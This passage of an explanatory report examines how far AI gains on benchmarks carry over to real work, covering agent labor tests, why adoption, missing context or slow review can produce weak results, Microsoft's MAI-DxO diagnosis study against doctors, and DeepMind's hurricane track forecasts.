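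Epoch AI has since tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, even though two of them lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. By contrast, the best result on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score with a stronger scaffold (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

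### Separating the causes of weak results

Agents can produce weak results in real work because their output is poor, checking it is slow, they lack context, or people are slow to adopt them. Better models would help with poor output, but a company whose engineers don't use its tools has an adoption problem.

Slow adoption lowers a firm's average time savings. If an agent saves its users 30% of their time, but only a quarter of the staff use it, the firm saves 7.5%. Chen and Stratton think such uneven use probably lowered their estimates. But it can't explain why finished work rose so much less than code in the same firms, since low use would limit both. It also doesn't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where screen recordings showed developers using AI in about 84% of the cases where it was allowed.

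To test whether a model failed because it lacked context, an evaluator can supply the context and see if the result improves. The developers in METR's trial said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, so better documentation might have helped. In Epoch AI's design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had been given many examples of the organisation's style, so the problem was more likely poor judgment than missing information.

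Poor output and slow checking are harder to separate, because bad work takes longer to check. The reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms had more code to read, but they also asked for revisions more often, so both causes probably contributed. Researchers could time reviewers on patches from agents and people, without telling them who wrote each one, and then compare only the patches they accepted. If agents' patches still took longer to review, checking would be slow even when the work was good, perhaps because the code is longer or the reviewer can't ask why the agent wrote it that way.

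### Medical diagnosis in simulation and in hospitals

Medical AI agents have produced impressive results in simulations, but there is much less evidence from their use in practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short case summary and must ask a separate "gatekeeper" model specific questions to get any further findings. The evaluation also counts the cost of doctor visits and medical tests, so a system can't simply order everything.

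Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Science* in October, reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

The doctors' working conditions made a large difference. They scored only 22% on the difficult cases without reference materials, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, and Microsoft tested neither. The comparison therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone, but not that it beats the care these patients would get.

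IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the study's own data show that much of the improvement in Microsoft's diagnostic system came from better general models, and that its panel of agents added to it. So gains in general ability do seem to carry over to simulated diagnosis.

The simulation leaves out parts of diagnosing a real patient. The gatekeeper answers from a complete written case, while a patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. A doctor would also have to decide whether to trust the system's suggestion, and a wrong suggestion could lead to unnecessary tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

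An earlier study from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School came closer to actual use. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice could not affect their care. The study also did not show whether doctors would make better decisions with the model's help.

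### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a clearer case of gains that carried over to real work. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind that predicts the path and strength of tropical storms.

During the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, the model predicted the paths of new storms more accurately than the main conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

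Forecasters can judge a storm model the same way in testing and in use, by how close the storm ends up to where the model predicted. Within days they know where the storm went, and nobody disputes it. They can't check a five-day forecast before they have to act on it, but they know from earlier storms how far off the model tends to be, so they don't have to redo its work each time.

DeepMind's model is a specialised forecasting system, not an agent that plans its own work, and one season is a small sample of storms. People still write the official forecasts and decide how much weight to give each model.
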